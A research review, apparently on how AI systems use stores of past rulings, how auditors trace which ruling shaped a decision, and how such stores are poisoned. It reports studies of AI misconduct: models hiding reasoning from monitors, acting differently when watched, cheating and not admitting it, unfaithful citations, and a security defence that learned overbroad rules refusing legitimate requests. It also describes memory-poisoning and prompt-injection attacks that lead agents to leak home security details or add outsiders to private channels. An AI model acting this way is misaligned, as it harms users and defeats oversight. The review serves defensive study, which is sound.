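Horty (2025) proves that this model is equivalent to a more traditional account of precedent, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule as long as the narrowed rule still supports the outcomes the earlier rule was used to justify. An operator that keeps written rules beside its rulings can narrow them in the same way. If the pharmacy answers the doctor, it can add "unless the user is a verified prescriber" to its rule "refuse when there is a sign of self-harm".

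### Why the recorded reason matters

How widely a ruling applies depends on the reason its author records. Suppose the pharmacy answers the doctor, and the next user is a verified prescriber who shows a sign of self-harm but is nobody's caregiver. If the recorded reason was "verified prescriber", the pharmacy must answer again. If it was "caregiver and verified prescriber", the pharmacy may still refuse, because it has never decided that being a verified prescriber is enough alone.

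A ruling recorded without a reason binds fewer new cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes an alternative called the result model, which uses only factors and outcomes. A past decision binds a new case only if the new case has all the factors that supported the decision and no additional factors against it. Suppose a store of rulings contains only H, in which the pharmacy refused a 15-year-old caregiver who showed a sign of self-harm. Under the result model, H does not bind the pharmacy when an adult caregiver shows the same sign, because the refusal may have depended on the first user's youth. If the pharmacy recorded the self-harm sign alone as its reason, H binds the adult's case too.

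This partly answers the objection that rulings may not explain why they were made. It also means that panel members have to agree only on a list of the factors that justified the outcome, not on a theory of autonomy or harm. If one member would refuse the 15-year-old because of her age and another because of the sign of self-harm, the panel can record both factors together. The ruling then applies to fewer cases, which is appropriate when the members agreed on so little.

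### What overruling requires

Suppose the pharmacy's clinical board comes to think ruling F was a mistake, because caregivers who don't know the danger level may harm their patients by accident. The board cannot distinguish the next such case from ruling F, because the factors are exactly the same. If the board answers because the user is a caregiver, the store will imply both that the self-harm sign outweighs the caregiver's role and that the role outweighs the sign. The board therefore has to overrule ruling F by taking it out of force and making the opposite ruling. Deleting ruling F without replacing it would leave the question undecided.

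The board must also look for other rulings that imply the same ranking. Ruling H is one of them if its recorded reason was the self-harm sign alone. The board can overturn ruling H, or keep the refusal and change the reason to "self-harm sign and under 18". The amended ruling is compatible with the new policy because it no longer implies anything about adults.

Not everyone who can edit a store should have this power. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds dates and a hierarchy of courts to a formal model of precedent, so that it can represent both overruled cases and cases decided *per incuriam*. A case is decided *per incuriam* when a court mistakenly goes against a binding precedent that it has no power to overrule. Neither kind of case binds later courts. In the pharmacy, a new decision by the board could overrule ruling F, while a contrary decision by a branch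 manager would be an error to correct.

### Contradictory entries

Contradictions can also arise from careless wording. Suppose ruling F is still in force when a pharmacist handles a request from another adult caregiver, who shows a sign of self-harm but has arranged for a neighbour to keep the tablets locked away. The pharmacist decides that the assistant should answer and records the reason as "she is a caregiver". The outcome of this ruling, J, is consistent with ruling F, but the recorded reason contradicts it. If the pharmacist had cited both her role and the locked-up tablets, ruling J would have distinguished ruling F. The best repair is to correct the reason and leave both decisions in place.

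Until someone does so, the store is inconsistent, and no new ruling can pass Horty's original test, which requires the enlarged store to be free of contradictions. Canavotto studies a weaker requirement that Horty suggested, under which a new ruling must not add any new contradictions. With rulings F and J both in force, the pharmacy may answer or refuse the next adult caregiver who shows a sign of self-harm, but the store still settles other questions. Canavotto proves that under this requirement at least one decision is always permitted, and that opposite decisions are never both required in the same case.

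An inconsistent store can also require fuller reasons for a decision. Suppose the next user is a 15-year-old caregiver who shows a sign of self-harm and whose tablets are locked away. The pharmacy cannot justify answering by her caregiver role alone, because treating that role as outweighing the self-harm sign and her youth combined would create a new contradiction. It can justify answering by her role and the locked tablets together. Likewise, it can justify refusing by the self-harm sign and her age together, but not by the sign alone.

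A program can check all this quickly. Canavotto shows that it only needs to compare the proposed ruling with those already in the store. If p stored rulings went the other way and q went the same way, this takes at most p + 2q comparisons, or 700 for a store with 300 opposing rulings and 200 on the same side. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would be impractical, because 20 factors on each side give 2⁴⁰ pairs, or about 1.1 trillion.

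Case Law Grounding follows the majority of similar cases, which hides contradictions because nine refusals outvote one approval. Under the reason model, a single approval with a badly worded reason instead shows up as a conflict that a person can investigate.

### Versions and expiry

There seems to be little research on managing successive versions of an AI system's rulings, but the legal models suggest what to record. Each entry should include the factors, the decision and the reason for it, the date it took effect, who made it and with what authority, and whether a later ruling has replaced it. An operator that overrules an entry should archive it in order to explain past answers and to restore the entry if the change was a mistake.

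The software should exclude overruled entries from the search. Embedding similarity doesn't depend on date or authority, so an overruled decision on identical facts will still rank as the best match. Relying on the model to identify the entry as obsolete would be risky, because recorded decisions strongly influenced the models that Yao and colleagues tested on refunds. Each entry's status and version number can stay in the database and out of the prompt, so that they don't affect the model's output.

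Language models may be able to help keep the records up to date. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a task in which a model reads a passage from a judgment and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. This ability would be useful for databases that flag overruled cases. However, recognising a sentence that announces a change is easier than noticing that ruling J contradicts ruling F when neither mentions the conflict.

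Some rulings should have an expiry date, such as those that depend on a law or product that may change. When a ruling expires, any ranking that it alone supported disappears, and decisions that were obligatory because of that ranking become optional. Before letting a ruling lapse, an operator could have a program list the past cases that the remaining rulings would no longer settle. A change in the facts does not by itself require revising a ruling. If Dana withdraws her consent to disclosure, the employer's assistant should stop giving the reason for her absence, but ruling E needs no revision.

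### From proofs to a working system

The logic can be applied only after someone has listed the factors, and with language models, listing them is probably the hardest part. A model would have to recognise a sign of self-harm in an ambiguous message and distinguish a verified prescriber from a user who merely claims to be one. If it misses a factor, the program will apply the logic correctly but to the wrong case. Models had trouble with exceptions in *SafePyramid*, which gives some reason for concern.

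Experiments on language models have tested other steps, such as selecting relevant precedents and deciding with past decisions in the prompt, but they used a ready-made store of rulings. A useful next experiment would have a model extract factors from several hundred real conversations, compare them with those that trained people identify, and count how many contradictions the checker correctly finds or falsely reports using the model's factors. It could also test whether people who write rulings give more precise reasons when a program warns them of a conflict.

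### When to train a ruling into the weights

Under the reason model, a ruling seems settled enough to train into the weights when the ranking it established has decided many cases, contradicts no other ruling, and has gone some time without a new exception. If the operator keeps adding exceptions to the ranking, it is still changing, and training would lock in an early version.

The training data should include the exceptions. A model trained only on refusals like ruling F might learn to refuse anyone who mentions self-harm, including the verified prescriber whom the pharmacy has decided to answer. Pairs of cases that differ in one factor, like the variations GPT-4 wrote for *Case Repositories*, would show the model which factors change the ruling.

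A ruling is harder to overrule once the model has been trained on it, because a new ruling in the store may not undo what the model has learned. The operator should therefore train only on rulings it does not expect to overrule, and keep the originals. As Feng and colleagues point out, a repository does not depend on any particular model, so the operator can attach it to the next model, which will not inherit the old one's training.

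## Can an auditor tell which example governed a decision?

An auditor can establish which rulings an AI system read before it made a decision, but usually needs experiments to find out which of them affected the decision. Suppose an employee named Dana complains that the office assistant told a colleague why she was absent. The auditor will ask which rulings were in the store that day, which of them were in the model's prompt, and which of those caused the disclosure. Good logs are enough to answer the first two questions but not the third, because a model can read a ruling and give an answer that agrees with it for some other reason.

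### What the logs settle

If the operator keeps dated versions of its rulings, the auditor can restore the set in use on the day of the decision. Reconstructing the prompt is harder, because a newer embedding model might rank the rulings differently when the auditor reruns the old request. It is safer for the software to save the whole prompt with every answer, including the order of the rulings, since reordering examples can change a model's prediction. The log should also record the model's version and settings, because nobody can repeat the decision without them.

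Such a log can rule out an entry. If ruling E pushed ruling A out of the prompt and a manager asks why the assistant ignored A, the log fully answers the question because it shows that the model never received A.

The log is much weaker evidence about the entries the model did read. Suppose the prompt contained ruling E, which permits disclosure with consent, and ruling B, which gave only the dates of a colleague's sick leave. The log would look the same under each of three explanations for the model's answer. The model may have wrongly concluded that Dana had agreed and applied ruling E. It may have copied the outcome of ruling B and overlooked the words "dates only". Or its training may have disposed it to answer a friendly question whatever the rulings were.

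### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Having the assistant cite the ruling it relied on may not show an auditor which ruling governed the decision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" because of its training, then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the page. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. An assistant does the same thing if it refuses to give out an address because of its training and then cites ruling A.

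The researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights trained to answer with citations. The model answered real user questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

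When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing up to 57 percent of citations as unfaithful. The figure is the rate at which the model cited a document after the researchers added a phrase to it, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. A relevant document about penguins might also deserve a citation for reasons unrelated to the added phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed that the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

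Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated an existing test with an added control and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents further trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it came from, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it came from the cited source.

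Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what causes it to cite a document. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activity at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded identically in both runs. The network apparently marks a name that occurs in both the document and the question. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

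Van Dort and Heuss could also control citations separately from answers. When they amplified the relevant parts of the network by a factor of 1.2, the model supplied over 90 percent of the citations it had omitted, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right. So far the evidence comes from one small model answering questions about single facts. If larger models work similarly, an assistant might cite ruling B for a question about sick leave simply because the ruling also mentions sick leave.

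### Reasons before and after the verdict

An operator might ask for an explanation as well as a citation. The value of an explanation depends partly on whether it comes before or after the verdict. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained their safety classifier, Class-RAG, to write its verdict first, then cite the examples that informed it, and then give its reasons. They chose this order for speed. In use, the classifier produces only the first token, and the system takes the probability of the word "unsafe" as its result, so the operator receives a number without a citation or reasons.

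Letting the classifier keep writing after its verdict would not help an auditor much, because that text cannot have influenced the verdict. The classifier also learned to justify answers that were already known, since a larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the sample reasons in its training data after Chen and colleagues had given it the correct label. They credit Class-RAG with transparency in decision-making, and an auditor can read its library and the four examples retrieved for each prompt, but cannot see how those examples led to the verdict.

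Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to write its reasoning down. A model can probably choose between two short rulings without written reasoning, so the text may leave out what decided the choice.

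Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning, and matching a request to a ruling is easy compared with some of them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models awaiting release, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

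Models are also gaining control over what their written reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

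These studies do not show that models often hide their reasons. AISI measured control only when it explicitly told models to omit something, and has no figures for ordinary use. None of the studies concerned precedents. An auditor can reasonably treat written reasoning as a lead, then test whether the ruling it mentions affected the decision. Questioning the model afterwards is not a good substitute for that test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes models that broke the rules of a cybersecurity exercise and did not reliably admit it when asked.

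### Decisions computed from precedents

An operator can depend less on the model's explanations if a program makes the final decision, as in Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding. The record of the gaming forum's decision about the map pack would list the six comments the model marked as relevant, so anyone could check the count. The auditor could also work out that without comment 2, which broke the tie in favour of removal, the vote would have been three to two for keeping the map pack.

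This counterfactual is unusually clean, because the model judges each past case in a separate prompt. Leaving one case out of the count has no effect on the other judgments. (Deleting comment 2 from the store would be a different test, since the retriever would then fetch a sixteenth case for the model to judge.)

The record does not show why the model marked comment 2 as relevant and comment 1 as irrelevant. Chen and Zhang ask only whether a case is a good precedent, "not why it is so", because writing a full argument for each one would take too much work. The auditor still faces 15 unexplained judgments, but each is narrow enough to examine separately. The auditor could change the free mod in comment 2 to a paid one and see whether the model still marks the comment as relevant. Two moderators who disagree about an outcome can also compare the precedents they selected to find where their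 judgments differ.

### Testing by removal

If the model makes the decision, the most direct test is to take a ruling out of the prompt and run the request again. Suppose a forum's model gives "remove" a probability of 0.80 when a ruling is in the prompt and 0.45 when it is not. The ruling accounts for 35 percentage points, and without it the model would have been slightly more likely to keep the post than to remove it. The remaining 0.45 comes from the rest of the prompt and the model's training.

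Some providers do not disclose their models' probabilities, so the auditor may have to run each version many times and count the outcomes. With 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.45 would be easy to detect. Detecting a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 would take roughly 550 runs of each.

Removing a ruling from the prompt shows how the model would have answered without reading it. An auditor who instead removes it from the store, as if nobody had written it, can get a quite different answer. If the employer deleted ruling E, the retriever would bring ruling A back into the prompt, and any change in the answer could be due to the loss of E or the return of A.

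A ruling can also influence a decision without the model following it. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the facts of past cases that deserved approval made models less likely to approve a new request. Removing an approved case might therefore raise the chance of approval. Editing the ruling is a more informative test than deleting it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the evidence the model uses for it. The auditor could change only "has agreed" to "has not agreed" in ruling E and check whether the assistant stops disclosing the reason for an absence.

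### Removing many entries at once

Testing entries individually becomes expensive when the prompt is long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, offer a cheaper method. They distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to produce it, and their method looks for causes. It keeps the model's original answer fixed and removes a random half, on average, of the sources in the context. It then computes how probable the original answer is with the remaining sources. After repeating this with different random selections, it fits the formula

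log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the original answer, d is the number of sources, and vᵢ is 1 if source i was in the prompt and 0 if it was not. The weight wᵢ is the source's score. A high score means that the answer becomes much less probable when the source is missing. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero, because a typical statement depends on only a few sources. This lets it manage with few trials. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

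Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and question answering with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 selections, it identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, which included removing sentences one at a time and measuring the model's attention. It also did better than ranking sentences by textual similarity to the answer. A retriever's similarity scores, which most systems can log without extra work, are therefore a poor guide to which ruling influenced a decision.

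The analysis takes about 32 times as much computing as the original answer. The trials can run in parallel, and an operator needs them only for disputed decisions or a random sample.

The method can miss a cause when one part of an answer follows from another. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The year comes from the context, but the age follows from the first sentence, so the method attributes the age to no source. The same problem affects any model that reasons before giving a verdict. If the auditor removes a ruling but keeps the written reasoning, the verdict will hardly change, because the reasoning already reflects the ruling. The auditor therefore has to let the model generate its reasoning from scratch in every trial.

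A low score can still be informative. If the model would have refused anyway because of its training, even a ruling that fully supports the refusal will score close to zero. The auditor can learn from this that the ruling was consistent with the training and was not needed.

### When two rulings say the same thing

Suppose the forum's store contains two near-duplicate rulings, and the retriever fetches both. The probability of "remove" is 0.80 with either or both in the prompt and 0.45 with neither. An auditor who took out one ruling at a time would see no change and conclude that neither had any influence, although together they raise the probability by 35 percentage points. *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on crediting the sources behind AI search results, notes this flaw in one-at-a-time removal. The flaw matters particularly for stores of rulings, because a retriever selects entries that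 are alike.

The standard remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It is the average amount each ruling adds when it enters the prompt, taken over every possible order of entry. Whichever duplicate enters first adds 0.35, and the other adds nothing. Each enters before the other in half of the orders, so each receives 0.175.

ContextCite also gives the duplicates equal credit, but its formula fits them poorly. The table shows its ordinary least squares fit to all four combinations, which gives each ruling a weight of 0.79.

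| Rulings in the prompt | Actual probability of "remove" | Probability from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Either one | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The formula assumes that a second copy adds as much as the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they recommend holding back a few trials to check its predictions. That check would reveal the problem here.

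Exact Shapley values require a trial for every combination of entries, which means four trials for two entries, 16 for four entries and 32,768 for 15 entries. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that removing one entry at a time is reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than using Shapley values.

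Class-RAG would be easy to test this way because it produces a single token and retrieves only four examples, so sixteen trials would cover every combination of them. But the classifier always had two safe and two unsafe examples during training, so removing one might change its verdict merely because the prompt is unfamiliar. An auditor could avoid this by instead replacing the example with an unrelated one that has the same label.

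For most operators, the simplest precaution is to group near-duplicate rulings and remove each group together. If either of two rulings would have been enough to produce the decision, there is no fact about which one governed it, so the auditor should name both.

### What can an auditor learn after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning leaves an auditor with less direct evidence about individual decisions.

| What the auditor wants to know | Retrieved rulings | Fine-tuned model |
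|---|---|---|
| What standard did the operator intend that day? | The dated version of the store | The published specification and the training data, if the developer shares them |
| Which examples did the model read for this answer? | The saved prompt | None, because the examples affected the answer only through the weights |
| Would the answer have been different without a certain example? | Run the request again without it | Retrain the model without it, or estimate the effect |
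| How does the system treat similar cases? | Test it with the store attached | Test it |

A published specification can help an auditor recognise a failure, but it is not evidence of what the model learned. Training data is closer to the cause of the model's behaviour, but a fine-tuning set may contain tens of thousands of examples, any of which could have affected a given answer. A prompt contains only a handful of rulings for the auditor to check.

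Researchers can estimate the influence of training examples in much the same way as ContextCite estimates the influence of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, datamodels, that predicts how a model's output would change if its developers had left out certain training examples. Testing the removal of a ruling from a prompt takes one more run of the model, while testing the removal of a training example takes another round of training. Retraining Class-RAG 32 times, at up to 3.5 hours of processor time each, would take up to 112 hours. Even so, 32 retrainings would probably be too few to separate the effects of its 61,128 training prompts, many of which resemble one another. Other methods avoid retraining, but they only approximate the influence, and an auditor without access to the model's weights and training data cannot use them.

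Behavioural tests work equally well with either method. The auditor can write pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether Dana has agreed, and see whether the answers differ as the norm requires. For an operator that only wants to know whether its assistant respects consent, these tests may be more useful than tracing a single decision. However, 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, which weakens these tests. Tests that look like ordinary traffic should reduce this problem.

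A system with a store still contains a trained model, so its auditor may need both kinds of evidence. If the assistant discloses Dana's illness with ruling E in the prompt and declines without it, the employer can correct the ruling. If it still discloses her illness after the auditor removes every ruling, the cause is in the other instructions or the weights. The auditor can test the instructions just as easily by removing them, but the weights are harder to test.

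## How can a store of rulings be poisoned, and what limits the damage?

An attacker can poison a store of rulings by writing to it directly, by planting material that the system later collects, or by giving an agent misleading experience from which it writes its own rules. The best-supported protections are limiting who can write to the store and recording where each entry came from. Filters that look for suspicious text do little, because a harmful ruling can read like any other, and in some experiments every record behind a bad rule was genuine.

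### Planted entries and planted documents

The simplest attack requires access to the store. In 2024, an attack called AgentPoison planted examples in an agent's memory that the retriever would fetch whenever a request contained a chosen trigger. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), this worked at least 80 percent of the time, even when fewer than one entry in a thousand was malicious. A 2025 attack called MINJA needed no access because it led the agent to write the malicious records itself during ordinary conversation. It succeeded 76.8 percent of the time.

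PoisonedRAG, also from 2024, planted text in a collection of documents to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, such as that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues tried this attack on two small models that read ten web passages per question, one of them malicious. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 37 and 80 percent of short factual questions.

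Companies now use planted text for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the person's AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The count covers attempts and does not measure how often assistants complied.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced planted rules from the first document or message to the eventual harm. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In one case, the attacker used an ordinary conversation to plant a rule that a smart-home assistant should share lock, camera and network details with an after-sales group without asking again. When the homeowner later asked for a maintenance summary, the agent sent the details out in all four combinations the researchers examined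 closely.

On average, the planted rule stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76.1 percent, acted on it in 53.7 percent and caused the intended harm in 50.3 percent. The largest drop, 22.4 points, came from agents that recalled the rule but did not act on it. These rates probably overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers designed each later task to give the agent a natural reason to recall the rule.

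### How genuine experience becomes a bad policy

Some agents turn records of past tasks into general policies, which gives attackers another process to corrupt. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) compared five ways to do this. A language model wrote scenarios in which an action is right under a narrow condition and wrong outside it. For example, a support agent should merge two customer tickets only if their account and order numbers match. The researchers kept 235 scenarios and built 1,016 cases from them, each with a clean and a poisoned version. Two people inspected every case.

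The agent formed a policy from one version and then handled a new request. Pan and colleagues counted only requests the model handled correctly both with no memory and with the clean version, so the results show how often poisoning spoiled a decision the model would otherwise have got right.

| What the attacker changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored policy itself | 20.4 | 83.0 | 90.6 |
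| The evidence, by replacing about three of four records with fabricated ones | 19.1 | 48.7 | 78.5 |
| The range of situations that genuine records cover | 46.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 |
| Which genuine records the agent keeps | 52.4 | 68.3 | 84.3 |
| The order in which the agent reads genuine records | 37.1 | 74.5 | 95.1 |

*Percent of decisions spoiled, with multiple-choice answers.*

Claude had the lowest average of the six models tested and Gemini the highest. When the models answered in their own words, the averages were higher, ranging from 49.0 to 87.1 percent.

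The last three attacks used no false records. To corrupt the selection, the researchers started with about nine records and kept four, mostly ones in which the wrong action had happened to work. DeepSeek V4 Flash then chose correctly on 28.8 percent of requests, compared with 96.2 percent when it formed its policy from all the records. To corrupt the order, they used the same six or so records but put those favouring the wrong action last. DeepSeek chose correctly 42.1 percent of the time with this order and 77.5 percent with random orders. Pan and colleagues found that the position of the final records and the method of updating the policy both affected the result.

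Claude resisted planted policies and fabricated records much better than it resisted a biased selection of genuine records. The comparison is rough because each row uses a different set of requests. How far the model is to blame is also unclear, because a person who read four reports of successful ticket merges and none of the failures might well conclude that merging is safe.

The experiment measures the damage an attacker could do, but not how hard the attack would be, because the researchers chose the cases and their order themselves. An operator could do the same damage by accidentally filing a lopsided set of cases.

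Existing defences helped little. Poisoning spoiled 58.8 percent of DeepSeek's decisions, averaged over the five attacks. A keyword filter left this figure unchanged, and asking a language model to judge the material lowered it by 1.3 points. The best of the five defences, A-MemGuard, lowered it to 50.6 percent. Almost all of that improvement came from the attack on order, where the rate fell from 56.8 to 21.4 percent. An operator might do better to keep the original records and periodically rebuild the policy from all of them.

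### A security defence that learned to block legitimate work

A defence can correctly recognise a real attack and still write a bad rule in response. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a program that reviews an agent's actions, writes a security rule when it finds harm, and retrieves these rules for later tasks.

One test of SED used a simulated version of the workplace chat service Slack. The agent, which ran on a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, read text containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it obeyed. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but it could then write a rule that treated adding people as unsafe in general, not only when the instruction came from untrusted text.

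Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times, each time with five legitimate requests to add or invite people. In the control condition, where SED had learned from a different attack, the agent completed all 50 requests. When SED had learned from the attack on the private channel instead, the agent completed only 18 and refused at least one legitimate request in every run. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not change, and SED still blocked the original attack in all 60 further attempts.

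The size of the effect varied. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 26 of the 50 requests. One attack was enough to produce the effect, and repeating it did not broaden the rule further. As the agent then processed harmless tasks, its success rate rose to 60 to 65 percent, but the rule stayed in memory.

SED's rule was too broad, like the pharmacist's ruling whose only reason was "she is a caregiver." Noor and Jiang tried two ways to make SED's rules more precise. In one, they gave the program a matching legitimate example along with the attack, and the completion rate rose from 52 to 82 percent.

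Their other method raised the rate to 88 percent by testing each rule before SED saved it. The test checked whether the rule accounted for who made the request and whether it would block any of eight legitimate requests written by a model. The program then narrowed rules that were too broad. On a different agent, gpt-oss-120b, the matching example did better (72 percent against 60). Some refusals remained even when the rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

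This attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored such instructions in all 16 trials, so SED had nothing to learn from. The study also covers only one defence and one kind of task. But SED sometimes mistook legitimate behaviour, such as adding an internal colleague, for harm, and could write a restrictive rule even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

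Five more direct attacks on SED failed. Fake audit logs and receipts never fooled its judge in ten attempts, and adding unrelated memories did not push the useful rule out of the search results. Noor and Jiang also cite results from Membrane, a similar defence. Poisoning 20 percent of its memory raised the attack success rate from 2.1 to 2.5 percent and the rate of wrongful refusals from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. Both systems are designed to write restrictions, so these results don't show that poisoning usually makes a store stricter. In *MemForm*, the poisoned policies often extended an action to cases where it was wrong.

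### What a vote among 15 precedents can guarantee

When a program decides by counting precedents, an operator can calculate how many planted rulings would change the result. Suppose a forum's program retrieves the 15 past rulings most similar to a new post, all of them relevant. Nine favour keeping the post and six favour removing it. An attacker then plants two rulings for removal that rank near the top. The program still counts only 15, so two genuine rulings drop out.

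| Genuine rulings that drop out | Votes to keep | Votes to remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that favour keeping | 7 | 8 | Reversed |
| One of each | 8 | 7 | Unchanged |
| Two that favour removing | 9 | 6 | Unchanged |

A planted ruling that displaces a majority vote cuts the majority's lead by two, because the majority loses a vote and the minority gains one. One planted ruling cannot reverse a vote of 9 to 6, whichever genuine ruling it displaces, but two can if both displace majority votes, which makes the vote 7 to 8. Reversing a vote of 10 to 5 takes at least three.

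New entries push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the operator can work out which rulings are at risk. For m planted rulings, set aside the m lowest-ranked genuine rulings and count the votes of the rest. If v₁ is the number of votes for the leading side and v₂ the number for the other, the result is safe whenever

v₁ − v₂ > m

In the first row of the table, 13 rulings remain and the votes are 7 to 6. The difference of 1 is not greater than 2, so there is no guarantee. In the second row, the votes are 8 to 5, and the difference of 3 is large enough for the guarantee to hold. An attacker who can edit existing rulings is more dangerous, because changing any two of the nine votes for keeping the post would reverse the result.

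This arithmetic works only if the model judges each ruling in a separate prompt. If the model read all 15 together, text in one planted ruling could change how it treated the other 14, so the attacker could affect more than one vote.

Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG on this principle. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and a program then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. For short written answers, one version extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough and has the model write a final answer using only those keywords. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) had already proved that majority votes give simpler classifiers the same kind of protection.

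With ten passages per question, Mistral-7B answered 81 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when nobody attacked it. For 71 percent, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage. On short written answers, the guarantee covered only 26 to 38 percent of questions, though the attacks they tried succeeded at most 15 percent of the time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Later work, including *RAGSentinel* (2026), also seeks such guarantees.

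The guarantee depends on how many planted entries reach the vote. In a test on short answers, it no longer held when five of the ten passages were malicious. That limit is reasonable for a web search, where an attacker will rarely control half the top results, but someone who can add two entries to a store of rulings can probably add eight. An operator could limit this by counting at most one vote per author. The guarantee also protects only the majority's decision, so if the store is full of honest mistakes, the system will keep repeating them.

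### Write permissions and records of origin

A vote is safer if few people can add to the store. The pharmacy could let branch managers propose rulings but apply only those the clinical board approves. But limiting who can add entries isn't enough when agents write their own, because an authorized agent may be repeating what an attacker told it.

The alternative is to tie an entry's authority to the original source of its content. *Ground Truth First* (2026) summarises a proof that an attacker can defeat checks based on an entry's text or the chain of entries it came from by disguising the text's origin, for instance by having the agent summarise it. It also describes a system that fixes each entry's authority by its origin at the time of writing. No attack succeeded against this system, and a computer checked the proofs of its guarantees. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that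 few systems enforce such rules when an entry is written, and points out that the rules depend on trustworthy information about the source.

A record of origin also helps after an attack. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each entry, how the entry arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. An operator can then isolate everything that came from one agent.

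*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of this kind of recovery. Researchers planted 30 entries in a store and scored seven repair procedures from 0 to 1. Procedures scored higher for removing the poison, keeping the good entries and preventing the poison from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64, while software that searched for suspicious content scored 0.036. The best procedure removed four of the five types of poison, but not poison entangled with legitimate content, which a person would probably have to separate.

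Showing the model the source is weaker protection than having software enforce it. In *The Envelope Layer*, Yuelin Han (2026) tested agents that received malicious messages from other agents. A strongly worded warning that the source was untrusted reduced the share of attacks that the model itself failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. The warning helped less when a forged header made the message appear to come from the local user. Records of how similar tasks had turned out had a larger effect than the warnings. Past successes made the model more likely to carry out the attack, and past failures made it less likely.

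### Reviewing entries

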